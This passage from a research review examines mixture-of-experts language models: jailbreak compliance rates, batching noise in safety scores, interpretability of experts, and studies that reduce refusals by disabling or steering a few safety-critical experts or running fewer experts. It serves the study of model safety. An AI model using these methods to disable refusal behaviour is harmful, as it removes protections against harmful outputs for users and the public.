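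An earlier CAISI evaluation gives a reason to doubt that architecture explains the gap between Chinese and American models. According to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, DeepSeek's 2025 models complied with 95 to 100% of harmful requests under public jailbreaks, compared with 5 to 12% for American models. The American models evaluated included OpenAI's gpt-oss, which uses a mixture of experts like DeepSeek's models.

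### What makes a fair comparison

Researchers comparing sparse and dense models must choose whether to match active or total parameters. If they match active parameters, as Chen and colleagues did, the sparse model has far more total parameters. Any advantage could then come from its extra capacity, and if the models tie, that capacity could be making up for harm from sparsity. If they match total parameters, the dense model does much more computation on each token. The Qwen3.5 pair is closer to a match on total parameters, and its dense model uses about nine times as many parameters per token as the sparse one.

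Chen and colleagues argue that extra capacity does not fully explain their robustness results, because the sparse models' lead was larger on adversarial questions than on standard ones. The larger lead is suggestive, but both kinds of model scored around 90% on the standard questions, which left less room for a gap there.

In *Robustness of Mixtures of Experts to Feature Noise*, Sun, Nittala and Burkholz (2026) instead matched total parameters and found a way sparsity itself could help. In their simplified linear model, each input belongs to one of several blocks and only that block carries useful information, but random noise affects all of them. A dense model picks up noise from every block, whereas a sparse one uses only the relevant expert. The best dense model limits the effect of this noise by shrinking each coefficient to a fraction pΣ/(pΣ + σ²) of its true value, where p is the share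 of inputs that belong to the block, Σ the strength of the signal and σ² that of the noise. For the sparse model, the fraction is Σ/(Σ + σ²). With four equally common blocks, a signal of 1 and noise of 0.25, the dense model keeps 50% of the true coefficient and the sparse model keeps 80%, while both would keep all of it if there were no noise.

There were similar gains in experiments with small classifiers that read a language model's internal activity. However, the theory assumes that the router always picks the right expert, and the alignment worry is that it sometimes won't. The theory explains how sparse models could be more robust when routing works, but it doesn't address refusal when routing fails.

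Differences in training may matter more than either kind of size. *SafeStart* (Baghaei Potraghloo, Shokoufa and colleagues, 2026) tested sparse models on 472 harmful requests, first plainly and then inside a jailbreak that tells the model not to refuse. The table shows how often seven of the models complied, as judged by an automatic classifier.

| Model | Total parameters | Routed experts chosen | Shared experts | Plain requests | With jailbreak |
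|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moonlight-16B | 16.0 billion | 6 of 64 | 2 | 37.3% | 86.9% |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 15.7 billion | 6 of 64 | 2 | 12.3% | 43.6% |
| Ling-lite-1.5 | 16.8 billion | 6 of 64 | 2 | 8.7% | 41.7% |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 14.3 billion | 4 of 60 | 1 | 7.6% | 46.6% |
| OLMoE | 6.9 billion | 8 of 64 | 0 | 3.4% | 24.2% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 20.9 billion | 4 of 32 | 0 | 1.7% | 6.6% |
| Qwen3-30B | 30.5 billion | 8 of 128 | 0 | 1.3% | 10.0% |

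The first three models have almost the same size and arrangement of experts, yet Moonlight complied with plain requests about four times as often as Ling-lite. Their routers differ in some details, but differences in data and safety training are a more likely explanation. If models this similar can differ by 29 points, we can learn very little about sparsity from a gap between a sparse model and an unrelated dense one.

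### Why the same model can get different scores

Comparing scores also assumes that each model's score is stable. Servers process many requests together in a batch, and the batch size can change the order in which a chip adds numbers. The order matters because chips round their results. At three significant digits, adding 0.004 to 1.00 twice gives 1.00, while adding the two small numbers first gives 1.01. A difference like this can change which of two nearly tied words the model picks next, and that may change the rest of the answer. In a sparse model, it can also change which of two nearly tied experts the model uses.

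Some methods for speeding up sparse models make them depend more strongly on the batch. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues describe systems that send tokens to experts that other requests in the batch are already using. One user's request can then affect which experts process another's.

Kadadekar (2026), in *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving*, measured the ordinary effect of batching, mainly on small dense models. In the first experiment, automatic scoring flagged 63 answers that seemed to switch between refusing and complying, or between right and wrong. A manual check found that only 17 had actually changed, which implies a rate of about 0.16%. Across 15 models, automatic scoring put the rate for safety questions between zero and 2.39%. Kadadekar then reran 55 suspected cases. Standard software reproduced 22 changes, while software that does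 the arithmetic the same way regardless of the batch produced none.

Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues reran the same tests on sparse models four times with the requests in a different order. Overall compliance changed by at most 2.75 points, but individual answers were less stable. For DeepSeek-V2-Lite under the jailbreak, 17 of the 472 replies went from safe to harmful between two runs, and 19 went from harmful to safe. The score therefore changed by only 0.4 points, although 7.6% of the replies changed category. For Qwen3-30B, only 1.7% of the replies changed category.

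These rates don't show that sparse models are less repeatable, even though they look much higher than Kadadekar's. The jailbreak pushes many requests close to the line between refusal and compliance, and nobody checked by hand which changed labels reflected a real change in behaviour. A fair test would give dense and sparse models the same requests on the same software.

If 36 replies changed, each equally likely to go in either direction, the safety score would typically shift by about six replies, or 1.3 points, so a gap of that size in a single run of a test this small could be chance. A single run also understates how many requests a persistent user can get answered. DeepSeek-V2-Lite answered 43.6% of the requests in one run, but about 47% in at least one of two runs.

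#### Running fewer experts

Operators can cause much larger changes when they speed up a model by running fewer experts than the developer intended. When Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues kept about two thirds of the chosen experts, compliance under the jailbreak rose by 18.4 points for Qwen1.5-MoE (from 46.6% to 65.0%), 9.5 points for OLMoE and 6.6 points for DeepSeek-V2-Lite. Scores on a general knowledge test fell by less than two points, so an operator who checked only accuracy would have missed the problem. Human reviewers, who counted only clearly harmful answers, found a rise of 13.6 points for Qwen1.5-MoE.

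Of the 101 Qwen1.5-MoE replies that became harmful, 92 differed from the original reply at the first token. Running all the chosen experts for the prompt and the first eight tokens of the reply, and fewer after that, kept compliance in all three models within 1.3 points of its original level.

This experiment varies the number of experts within a single model, so there is no need to find a comparable second model. But the models were trained with all their chosen experts, and a model trained with fewer from the start might refuse just as well. The effect also didn't hold for every model, since Moonlight and Qwen3-30B refused more often with fewer experts.

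Sparsity probably does not have to make a model much less safe, because the sparse models Qwen3-30B and GPT-OSS-20B complied with fewer than 2% of plain harmful requests and no more than 10% under the jailbreak. A smaller effect in either direction could easily be hidden by differences in training, tests and serving software. To detect it, researchers would have to train sparse and dense models on the same text, give them the same refusal training, match them once by active parameters and once by total parameters, and test each model several times.

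## What experts specialise in and whether sparsity makes a model easier to interpret

Refusal tests don't show which parts of a model produced a refusal. Interpretability researchers try to find out by studying what individual parts of a network do. A mixture-of-experts model looks easier to study than a dense one because it is already divided into experts, and anyone running it can see which experts the router chose. If each expert had one recognisable job, a developer could check which jobs were involved in a bad answer. That would help much less if each expert did many unrelated things.

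### Superposition and why routing might reduce it

The main obstacle to interpreting a network is superposition, where the network stores more concepts than it has neurons. Suppose a layer with two neurons must store three concepts. It can give each concept a direction, spaced 120 degrees apart: (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). When only the first concept is present, reading along its direction gives 1, and reading along the other two gives −0.5. The network can set the negative values to zero, which leaves only the correct reading. When the first two concepts appear together, each reads 0.5 instead of 1.

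Such errors are rare if the concepts are rare. If each of the three appears independently in 10% of inputs, about one in ten of the inputs that contain any of them contains more than one. If each appears in 1% of inputs, the figure is about one in a hundred. When concepts are rare, superposition therefore lets the network represent more concepts than it has neurons with few errors, but it makes the neurons hard to interpret. In the example, the first neuron responds to all three concepts, so it is hard to tell from its activity alone which one is present. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic, and a neuron that responds to only one concept monosemantic.

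*Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts* (Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson, 2025) gives two reasons why routing might reduce superposition. First, a neuron reserved for a rare concept wastes computation most of the time in a dense model. An idle expert's neurons use no computation, so an MoE model can reserve such neurons with less waste. Second, routing limits which concepts can interfere with each other. Among 100 concepts in one dense layer, 4,950 pairs could interfere, but splitting the concepts evenly among four experts, with only one running at a time, reduces that to 1,200.

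### A toy model of superposition in experts

Chaudhari and colleagues tested this idea by adding experts to a toy model that Elhage and colleagues introduced in 2022. The input is a list of 100 numbers, each standing for one concept and most of them zero. The network must squeeze the list into 20 hidden dimensions and then reconstruct it. The sparse versions divide the same 20 dimensions among 4, 10 or 20 experts, and a learned router picks 1, 2 or 5 of them respectively. The researchers measured superposition as the number of concepts stored per dimension:

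(1/k) · Σₑ pₑ · ‖Wᵉ‖² / m

Here m is the number of dimensions in each expert and pₑ is how much the model uses expert e. ‖Wᵉ‖² is the sum of the squares of the expert's weights. It roughly equals the number of concepts the expert stores, because each fully stored concept adds about one. An expert that stores eight concepts in five dimensions scores 1.6, and any score above one indicates superposition.

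The dense model had the highest score, and the score fell as the number of experts rose. The sparse models tended to stop at about one concept per dimension. But superposition was useful in this task. The sparse models had less of it and reconstructed their inputs less accurately than the dense model at every setting, though the gap shrank as the number of experts grew.

The three sparse models ran 25%, 20% and 25% of their experts, so they differed in the number of experts but hardly in sparsity. This comparison therefore supports the claim that networks with more experts are more monosemantic, rather than the headline finding that sparser networks are. The evidence about sparsity itself comes from even smaller models, with two or three input concepts and one active expert, in which adding experts gave cleaner representations. The measure is also ambiguous, because Chaudhari and colleagues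 describe pₑ both as the probability that the model uses an expert and as the expert's average weight. The probabilities add up to k, the number of active experts, while the weights add up to one. If they used the weights, dividing by k would lower the score of the models with larger k whatever the experts had learned. This would not affect the four-expert model, where k is 1.

Less superposition also does not guarantee readable neurons. Two concepts stored along (0.7, 0.7) and (0.7, −0.7) do not interfere, yet both neurons respond to both concepts. Many experts also still had superposition. Of 1,000 experts from 100 toy models with an ordinary random start, 461 stored no concept cleanly.

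### Probing neurons in twelve language models

In *The Expert Strikes Back*, Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) looked for the same effect in real language models. They compared six sparse models, including OLMoE, Qwen3-30B and Mixtral, with six dense ones, matching them by active parameters where possible. They tested 58 concepts that a program can identify in text: 16 parts of speech, 12 features of LaTeX (a language for typesetting mathematics), 20 features of computer code, and 10 simple properties such as whether a token contains a digit.

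In their method, sparse probing, the researchers collected 5,000 tokens for each concept, half of them examples of it. They then trained a simple classifier, or probe, to recognise the concept from the activity of k neurons, choosing those whose average activity differed most between examples and non-examples. They varied k, which is unrelated to the number of experts a router picks, from 1 to 64. The number of neurons a probe needs shows whether a single neuron tracks the concept or the model spreads it across dozens. They scored probes by F1, which combines the share of the probe's positive answers that are correct with the share of true examples it finds, and is 1 for a perfect probe.

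Probes on the sparse models often came close to their best score using a single neuron. Probes on the dense models did much worse with one neuron and improved as they used more. The sparse models scored higher in all four categories of concept. OLMoE, with about one billion active parameters and seven billion in total, also scored higher than OLMo-7B, a dense model with about the same total. Herbst and colleagues conclude that routing, not size, explains the difference. They also found that sparser models had cleaner neurons. Mixtral, which runs 2 of 8 experts, scored noticeably lower than Qwen3-30B, which runs 8 of 128.

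#### Whether the method favours sparse models

Two choices in the method could produce some of this advantage. First, for each concept and each number of neurons, Herbst and colleagues reported only the best layer in a dense model and the best expert in the best layer of a sparse one, which gave the sparse model far more candidates. Second, they tested each expert only on tokens routed to it, which left fewer tokens per test and made each score noisier. The highest of many noisy scores tends to be high partly by chance.

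The table estimates how much luck could add. It assumes that routing is even, that a quarter of the tokens are held back for testing, as in the study, and that every candidate's true accuracy is 80%.

| Model | Candidates per concept | Test tokens per candidate | Gain from luck alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-7B (dense) | 32 | 1,250 | 2 points |
| Mixtral | 256 | about 310 | 6 points |
| OLMoE | 1,024 | about 160 | 10 points |
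| Qwen3-30B | 6,144 | about 80 | 15 points |

These figures overstate the problem, because real candidates differ in quality and the top scorer is often the best one. But the bias favours sparse models over dense ones, and sparser models over less sparse ones, which matches the direction of the reported results. It also shrinks as scores approach 100%, so it could help create a gap that is widest for single neurons. Herbst and colleagues describe a training set and a test set, but no third set for choosing the best candidate.

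Filtering the tokens can also change the proportion of positive examples in the test. On a balanced set, a probe that labels every token as an example of the concept has an F1 of 0.67. If 90% of the tokens that reach an expert are examples of the concept, the same useless probe scores 0.95. Herbst and colleagues acknowledge that the router acts as a first filter, but they do not mention rebalancing the tokens afterwards.

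It is reasonable to test a neuron only on the tokens its expert receives, because a neuron in an idle expert contributes nothing and interpreting the model depends on what the neuron means when it runs. But it also matters how many examples the neuron misses because the router sent them to other experts. A fairer comparison would divide each dense layer into as many blocks of neurons as the sparse layer has experts, choose the best performers on separate data, and count the tokens an expert never received as misses.

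Another weakness of the trend with sparsity is that the models also differ in expert size. A Mixtral expert has 14,336 neurons and a Qwen3-30B expert has 768, so smaller experts could explain the result just as well as sparser routing.

Evidence from another method suggests that the basic finding is at least partly right. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) looked for neurons that detect particular pairs of adjacent words. In dense models, probes seemed to find them almost perfectly, but the text that activated each neuron most strongly contained the right pair close to 0% of the time. A probe can therefore score well on a concept that no neuron represents, which is another reason for caution about the 58 concepts. In the sparse Gemma 4 26B, however, the most strongly activating text contained the right pair in 20.1% of cases. Shabalin and Piotrowski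 attribute this to the much larger number of neurons in MoE models. Sparse models probably have more neurons with narrow meanings, but it is still unclear how large the advantage is and whether sparsity itself causes it.

### Labelling whole experts

If an expert's neurons are fairly clean and the router sends it only some tokens, the whole expert might have a function that a person could describe. To test this, Herbst and colleagues searched two million tokens of text for the passages where each expert changed a token's vector the most. For each expert, they gave a language model 20 of these passages and the words that the expert's output made more likely, and asked for a one-sentence description of what the expert does. A language model then judged which of 20 new passages fitted the description. Half of the new passages came from other experts in the same layer.

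They did this for every expert in eight layers of OLMoE, three of Qwen3-30B and three of ERNIE-4.5. Most descriptions had an F1 above 0.8. One expert in OLMoE closes brackets in LaTeX formulas, and its description had an F1 of 1.0. Another completes the jargon of role-playing games, a third handles the endings of chemical names, and an expert in Qwen3-30B responds to the administrative geography of Iran.

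Some descriptions failed. For example, one OLMoE expert was described as completing common abbreviations because 11 of its 20 passages contained "i.e.", but it also turns "An" into "Answers" and "j" into "jungle", and completes file paths and web addresses.

Even a high score is based on only a small part of what an expert does. OLMoE sends each token to 8 of 64 experts, so an average expert processes about 250,000 of the two million tokens. The description and its positive test examples come only from the 40 passages where the expert had the strongest effect. A high score shows that these passages have something in common, but the rest may not. Shabalin and Piotrowski found this pattern in single neurons of a dense model, where the text that activated a neuron most strongly had a clear theme but text sampled from its whole range of activity was more mixed.

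Herbst and colleagues also checked whether the descriptions predict an expert's effect on the output. For 30 OLMoE experts, they had a language model write sentences in which the expert should promote a particular word, such as "room" in "the elephant in the room". In most cases the expert was among the top eight contributors to that word in its layer, and often it was the largest. On sentences written for other experts, the router left the expert out 80% of the time, but this is weak evidence because the router leaves out an average OLMoE expert 87.5% of the time. The result for matching sentences is better evidence, although the researchers estimated each expert's contribution without removing the expert to see what changed.

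In *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts*, Ternovtsii and Bilak (2026) blocked individual experts in a small model of about 80 million parameters. Blocking one associated with places cut the probability of place words by 23%, and blocking one associated with time cut the probability of time words by 34%. Blocking experts associated with numbers or with connectives such as "moreover" had almost no effect, because the router rarely chose them for the test sentences.

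Making experts smaller does not by itself give each one a single meaning. Each expert in this model has only one neuron, about as narrow as an expert can be, yet when Ternovtsii and Bilak inspected all 8,192, only about 15% had a single clear theme and 65% were moderately polysemantic.

### Domains, tokens or tasks

Researchers have disagreed for years about what experts specialise in. Some found experts for broad domains, such as biology or code. Others found that routing mostly follows surface features, such as which token is being processed. Herbst and colleagues argue that experts specialise in narrow tasks. For example, one expert works mainly in LaTeX, but "closes brackets" describes it better than "mathematics" does.

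In at least some models, routing depends on more than the token itself. Ternovtsii and Bilak gave their model the word "bank" in a sentence about a river and in one about finance, and only one of the four experts chosen at the first routing step was the same in both.

Herbst and colleagues sorted OLMoE's vocabulary into between 10 and 5,000 clusters of similar tokens, and measured how far each expert's tokens departed from the average for its layer, on a scale from 0 to 1. In late layers, the tokens that experts promoted departed from the average much more when the clusters were narrow than when they were broad. The researchers took this as evidence that experts specialise in tasks rather than domains. However, merging clusters can hide a difference between two distributions but never create one, so narrow clusters will nearly always give higher scores, even for an expert that specialises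 in a broad field. The bracket closer's scores are more persuasive. With 5,000 clusters, it scored 0.065 for the tokens it receives and 0.349 for those it promotes, which means that it receives all kinds of tokens but promotes only a few.

#### Splitting a layer's output into features

The most detailed study so far avoids choosing categories in advance. Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SAE Interprets MoE*, trained a sparse autoencoder on each of three layers of Qwen3-30B. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rewrite a layer's output as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary, here of about a million. The features tend to be easier to interpret than neurons. Because an MoE layer's output is a weighted sum over experts, the strength of each active feature divides exactly among them:

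fᵢ = Σⱼ gⱼ (wᵢ · uⱼ) + bᵢ

Here gⱼ is the router's weight for expert j, uⱼ is that expert's output, wᵢ is the direction that detects feature i, and bᵢ is a constant. Zhuo and colleagues averaged each expert's share over 1.5 billion tokens and counted an expert as dominating a feature if its share was at least 20%.

Between 85% and 93% of features had one or two dominant experts. Experts' contributions to features were also much more uneven than the router's weights. In layer 30, the top-ranked expert received 23% of the weight on average, but the largest contributor to an active feature supplied 51% of that feature. Counting how often the router picks an expert, as most earlier studies did, is therefore a poor measure of what the expert contributes.

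Zhuo and colleagues then had a language model describe the features and group layer 30's experts by theme. The experts fell into domains and, within them, narrower subfields. Of the 128 experts, 28 dealt with computing, 21 with text formatting, and 20 with mathematics and reasoning. For one expert, 87% of the sampled features concerned Java, compared with 2% for the other experts. Another dealt with web page code, and a third with geometry. These findings suggest that the domain and task accounts are both partly right, since many experts handle a narrow task within a recognisable field.

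But some experts specialise in two unrelated topics. Expert 72 covers both programming algorithms and physical fitness. *RouterInterp* (Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde, 2026) argues that such mixtures are normal, applying the superposition argument to whole experts. Java and fitness rarely appear in the same sentence, so one expert can handle both without the two interfering. Load balancing may add to the effect. If a batch of training text covers only a few topics, spreading its tokens evenly forces the router to divide each topic among many experts.

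To test whether each expert specialises in one coherent domain, Lasy and colleagues found the 20 features that best predicted when the router would choose each expert, then grouped all these features by meaning into about 50 clusters. A specialised expert's 20 features would all fall into one cluster, while 20 random features would fall into about 16.6. The average was 11.3 clusters per expert in one layer of gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 in the last tested layer of OLMoE, about two thirds of the way from a single cluster to the number expected by chance.

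These results look much less tidy than those of Zhuo and colleagues, but part of the gap comes from the methods. Twenty features about programming could easily fall into several of 50 clusters, while Zhuo and colleagues would count them all as computing. Lasy and colleagues also studied what leads the router to choose an expert, whereas Zhuo and colleagues studied what the expert then outputs, and the two teams used different models. However, a dictionary of a million features may split one broad concept into many narrow ones, each tied to a single expert, which would make experts look more separate than they are. A label such as "Java" or "closing brackets" is best read as describing an expert's main function.

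### The standing committee

*The Illusion of Specialization* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) seems to contradict all this. The study ran OLMoE, Qwen3-30B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite on questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 school and university subjects, and grouped the subjects into nine domains, such as mathematics, law and medicine. The router in each layer gave most weight to nearly the same experts in all nine domains. On average, two domains shared more than seven of their top eight experts in OLMoE and Qwen3-30B.

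They call the core of this group a standing committee. An expert is a candidate for the committee if it ranks in the layer's top k in more than 80% of the domains, meaning at least eight of the nine. The committee consists of the candidates that no other candidate beats on both average rank and consistency of rank. Committees had between one and five members.

| Model and layer | Committee members | Share of experts | Share of routing weight |
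|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite, layer 19 | 4 of 64 | 6.3% | 70.5% |
| Qwen3-30B, layer 33 | 5 of 128 | 3.9% | 67.0% |
| OLMoE, layer 16 | 3 of 64 | 4.7% | 44.0% |
| OLMoE, layer 8 | 2 of 64 | 3.1% | 29.7% |

DeepSeek-V2-Lite's two shared experts did not prevent this, since a committee formed among its routed experts anyway.

The result depends heavily on which tokens and texts Wang and colleagues examined. Except where they say otherwise, they recorded the routing at the last token of each question. Multiple-choice prompts usually end the same way whatever the subject, so the router may just be responding to that ending. To check, they repeated the analysis on web text in ten languages, using DeepSeek-V2-Lite, and again found small committees in every layer they reported. But across the 14 layers they list for web text, only 8 of the 32 committee members from the exam questions reappear.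 Although that is more than chance would produce, it suggests that most committees are specific to one kind of text.

Wang and colleagues also switched off the committee in one layer at a time. This cut the model's accuracy from 39% to 12%, 9% and 3% in the three layers they highlight, and the model gave no answer to more than a third of the questions. These experts therefore matter for answering exam questions. But the researchers acknowledge that they did not switch off other experts for comparison, so the test does not show that committee members matter more than others with equally large weights.

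#### Whether committees and specialists conflict

A task can be narrow and still come up in every subject. Wang and colleagues found that words such as "the", "in", "which" and "suppose" repeatedly activated the committee's members, while technical terms were spread across other experts. Herbst and colleagues would class an expert for articles or question words as a narrow specialist, while Wang and colleagues would class it as a committee member.

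Some experts seem to be both committee members and specialists. In OLMoE's last layer, the committee consists of experts 17, 52 and 60. If Herbst and colleagues number the layers from zero, as is common in code, expert 17 is also the one they found specialises in closing LaTeX brackets. In Qwen3-30B, Wang and colleagues list experts 40, 65 and 116 as the committee in layer 30, and experts 24, 57 and 92 in layer 31. Either could be the layer that Zhuo and colleagues call layer 30. In either case, the committee includes an expert they describe as a programming specialist, in competition problems (expert 40) or web pages (expert 57).

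These findings are compatible, but they limit what we can infer from an expert's label. An expert whose strongest effects are all in LaTeX can also receive a large share of the routing weight on questions about law. A developer who removed that expert to stop the model from writing formulas could also damage many of its other abilities.

### From single experts to a model's behaviour

Oversight requires explaining a model's behaviour, and no expert produces a behaviour alone. A layer that chooses k of its E routed experts can form E!/(k!(E−k)!) different sets.

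| Model | Experts chosen per layer | Possible sets in one layer |
|---|---|---|
| OLMoE | 8 of 64 | 4.4 billion |
| Qwen3-30B | 8 of 128 | 1.4 trillion |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 6 of 384 | 4.3 trillion |
| Kimi K3 | 16 of 896 | about 7 × 10³³ |

Zhuo and colleagues used 1.5 billion tokens. Even if each token had gone to a different set of experts, the tokens would have covered about 0.1% of the possible sets in one layer of Qwen3-30B. Most sets probably never occur, because experts that respond to similar text tend to run together. But testers cannot list in advance all the sets that an unusual prompt might activate.

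Within one layer, the problem is easier than these numbers make it look. The layer adds its experts' outputs together, so someone who understood each expert could work out the effect of any set. The difficulty comes from later layers, which apply attention, nonlinear functions and new routing decisions to the sum, so a small change in one layer can alter which experts the next layer uses.

Ternovtsii and Bilak found a related problem when they steered two experts at once. Pushing their model's router towards the time expert alone raised the probability of time words by 567%. When they also pushed it towards the place expert in the same layer, that gain fell to 41%, because each push changed the scores of every expert in the layer. The effects nearly added up when they steered experts in different layers.

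Researchers are starting to build tools that take routing into account. In *The Router Already Knows*, Bistras and Johnson (2026) trained a separate small dictionary of features for each expert in one layer of Gemma 4 26B. Together, the dictionaries captured 51.8% of the variation in the experts' outputs. Shuffling which dictionary went with which expert lowered the figure to 38.7%. Part of the gain is geometric, since each expert can write to at most a quarter of the model's dimensions. Bistras and Johnson have not tested whether a person can understand the features or whether changing them affects the model's behaviour.

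Circuit tracing, which follows a computation from feature to feature through a whole model, would come closer to what oversight needs. Shabalin and Piotrowski found that raw neurons can be the units of such a trace. This could suit sparse models if their neurons are cleaner, but the main results come from dense models. Other researchers are trying to make circuits easier to follow by training models in which most individual weights are zero.

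Labels could still help developers decide where to look. If a model gave a dangerous answer, they could list the experts that contributed most to it and then remove each one to see what changed. But the absence of a worrying label is not evidence of safety, because none of the 58 concepts that Herbst and colleagues probed concerns harm, honesty or refusal, and labels for routed experts leave out attention, which processes every token. Herbst and colleagues recommend treating labels as tentative and checking them by removing experts and testing on unfamiliar text. They also warn that knowing what experts specialise in could help an attacker find the parts of a model that support its safe behaviour. This is a real concern for open-weight models, because anyone can search them for safety-critical experts.

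## Where refusal is located in a mixture-of-experts model

An expert is safety-critical if removing or altering it reduces a model's refusals of harmful requests more than doing the same to a typical expert would. Several research groups have changed how often sparse models refuse by altering a few experts, but they disagree about why this works. One explanation is that the router sends harmful requests to a few experts that have learned to refuse. The other is that the router sends each request to experts for its topic, whatever the user intends, and that refusal comes from computation inside those experts or elsewhere in the layer, such as attention.

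If a few experts produce most of the refusal behaviour, developers could make the model safer by strengthening those experts or spreading their role across more experts. If refusal instead comes from whichever experts handle a prompt's topic, there is no small group to protect, and forcing the prompt onto other experts would mostly make the model worse at that topic.

### Evidence for a few safety-critical experts

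Lai, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *SAFEx*, recorded which experts sparse models used most on three sets of prompts: harmful requests, the same requests rewritten as jailbreaks, and harmless requests. They labelled the experts used heavily on both harmful sets as detectors of harmful content. Other experts were used heavily on the plain harmful requests, which the models usually refuse, but not on the jailbreaks, which succeed more often. Lai and colleagues took these other experts to control refusal.

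To test the detectors, they trained simple classifiers to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones, each using the output of a single expert. The classifiers did better with the detectors than with randomly chosen experts nearby. To test the control experts, they disabled the whole group and counted how many plain harmful requests the model still refused.

| Model | Routed experts disabled | Refusal rate before | Refusal rate after |
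|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 12 of 6,144 | 93.6% | 71.6% |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 5 of 1,440 | 87.4% | 65.0% |
| DeepSeekMoE-16B | 5 of 1,728 | 85.2% | 64.4% |
| Mixtral | 2 of 256 | 70.8% | 51.2% |

A drop of about 20 points is a large effect for less than 1% of a model's experts. But every model still made roughly three quarters of its original refusals, so most of the behaviour must have come from elsewhere. Jailbreaks lowered Qwen3-30B's refusal rate further, to 45.2%, with all its experts in place.

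The choice of experts mattered. When Lai and colleagues used a less careful selection method on Qwen3-30B, it picked 15 experts instead of 12, but disabling them lowered refusal by only 7 points.

*Steering MoE LLMs via Expert (De)Activation* (Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues, 2025) showed that favouring certain experts can also make a model safer. Its method, SteerMoE, compares routing on the same harmful prompt followed by either a refusal or a harmful answer. Each expert's score is the difference in how often the router chose it in the two cases. An expert chosen for 30% of the tokens in refusals and 10% in harmful answers would score 20 percentage points.

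Across six models, favouring the experts linked to refusal raised the share of safe responses by up to 20 percentage points. The models still answered all 100 harmless requests with alarming-looking wording, such as "How to capture precious moments?", so the gain did not come from refusing everything. Their writing also stayed fluent.

The same approach worked for faithfulness, which here means sticking to a document the user supplies. Fayyaz and colleagues compared routing on questions with and without the passage that contained the answer. Favouring the experts that ran more often when the passage was present improved faithfulness by up to 27 points, with little effect on an ordinary reading test. But a faithful answer can be false, as when a document stated that Google had developed the iPod and the change led Qwen3 to answer "Google" instead of "Apple". This behaviour suits a system meant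 to report what its documents contain, but it would make a model worse at catching their errors.

Shifting the routing the other way lowered safety by up to 41 points, though the effect varied widely. In a test of 50 harmful requests, gpt-oss-120b responded safely to 90% after the routing change alone, to all of them under a well-known jailbreak prompt alone, and to none under both together. Fayyaz and colleagues conclude that alignment is concentrated in a subset of experts. The test also suggests that this model's refusals depend on more than one mechanism, since neither the routing change nor the prompt did much alone.

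Neither of these studies compares the drop in refusal with the effect of disabling ordinary experts. *Mixture of Tunable Experts* (Dahlke, Klagges and colleagues, 2025) makes that comparison on DeepSeek-R1. Disabling 10 of the model's 14,848 routed experts led it to answer about 40% of the questions it had refused, compared with about 9% when 10 random experts were disabled. Its score on MT-Bench, a general test of conversation, did not fall. On a larger set of 1,360 prompts about sensitive topics, disabling the same 10 experts turned 52% of refusals into answers.

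However, most of these refusals concerned politically sensitive subjects, especially events in China. The ten experts might therefore specialise in Chinese politics rather than in refusal, and the model might still refuse to explain how to make a weapon when they are off. DeepSeek-R1 also refused a question about what had happened at the Berlin Wall the day before, but answered it once the ten experts were off, which is some evidence that their role is not limited to Chinese politics.

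### Evidence that routing follows topic

*RASET* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared refusals with compliant answers to the same request, and harmful prompts with harmless ones on the same topic. It found that routing changes far more with topic than with refusal or compliance. *RARE* (Zhang, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026), by an overlapping team, changed models' behaviour while largely preserving their choice of experts. It raised the average accuracy of six sparse models on TruthfulQA from 41.0% to 58.6%, and could also alter refusal.

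In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found that harmful prompts shift a dense model's internal vectors in a consistent direction and that refusal depends on this shift. Marbut, Wheeler and Olson (2026) adapted their technique in *Decomposing Refusal Steering in Mixture-of-Experts Models* to look for the refusal signal itself in three sparse models. They measured the shift both in the output of a whole layer, which combines attention, the experts and everything carried over from earlier layers, and in the output of a single expert. They then tested how much interfering with each signal changed the models' answers to 100 harmful requests.

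Every test was run with no system prompt (the instructions an operator places before the user's text), with a brief one telling the model to refuse harmful requests, and with a longer one giving safety guidelines. The table shows the share of harmful requests each model answered, averaged over the three conditions.

| Model | No interference | Whole-layer signal | One expert, any layer | One expert, same layer |
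|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 3% | 81% | 58% | 38% |
| Mixtral | 20% | 82% | 60% | 18% |
| OLMoE | 50% | 92% | 85% | 90% |

Marbut and colleagues found that one expert's signal achieved 78% of the whole-layer effect on average when they could choose an expert from any layer. It achieved 54% when the expert had to be in the layer where the whole-layer signal worked best.

These percentages are somewhat too high because they include requests that the models would have answered anyway. OLMoE answers half the harmful requests when unmodified, so a change that did nothing would still score about 55% on that model. Counting only the increase in answers lowers the averages to about 73% and 45%. In Mixtral, a single expert in the same layer had no effect.

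One expert's output can carry much of the refusal signal even if that expert does not produce the signal. An expert's output depends on the vector it receives, so if attention or an earlier layer has already marked a request as one to refuse, many experts could pass that mark along. Marbut and colleagues also computed each expert's signal on every prompt, including prompts that the router would normally have sent to other experts. Their test therefore measures what an expert's output contains when the expert runs, which may differ from what it contributes in normal use.

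#### How well routing statistics predict which experts matter

If a few experts specialised in refusal, the router should choose them more often for harmful prompts, and interfering with their signals should have an unusually large effect. Marbut and colleagues tested this by comparing the experts whose selection differed most between harmful and harmless prompts with randomly chosen experts whose selection differed less.

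In gpt-oss-20b, the experts picked out by routing had a significantly larger effect on refusal than the random experts. Without a system prompt, interfering with one of them led the model to answer 32% of harmful requests on average, compared with 12% for the random experts. In OLMoE and Mixtral, their effect was not significantly larger. In Mixtral with the brief instruction to refuse, it was much smaller (4% against 21%). Across the three models and three system prompts, the correlation between an expert's difference in selection and its measured effect on refusal ranged from −0.35 to 0.32.

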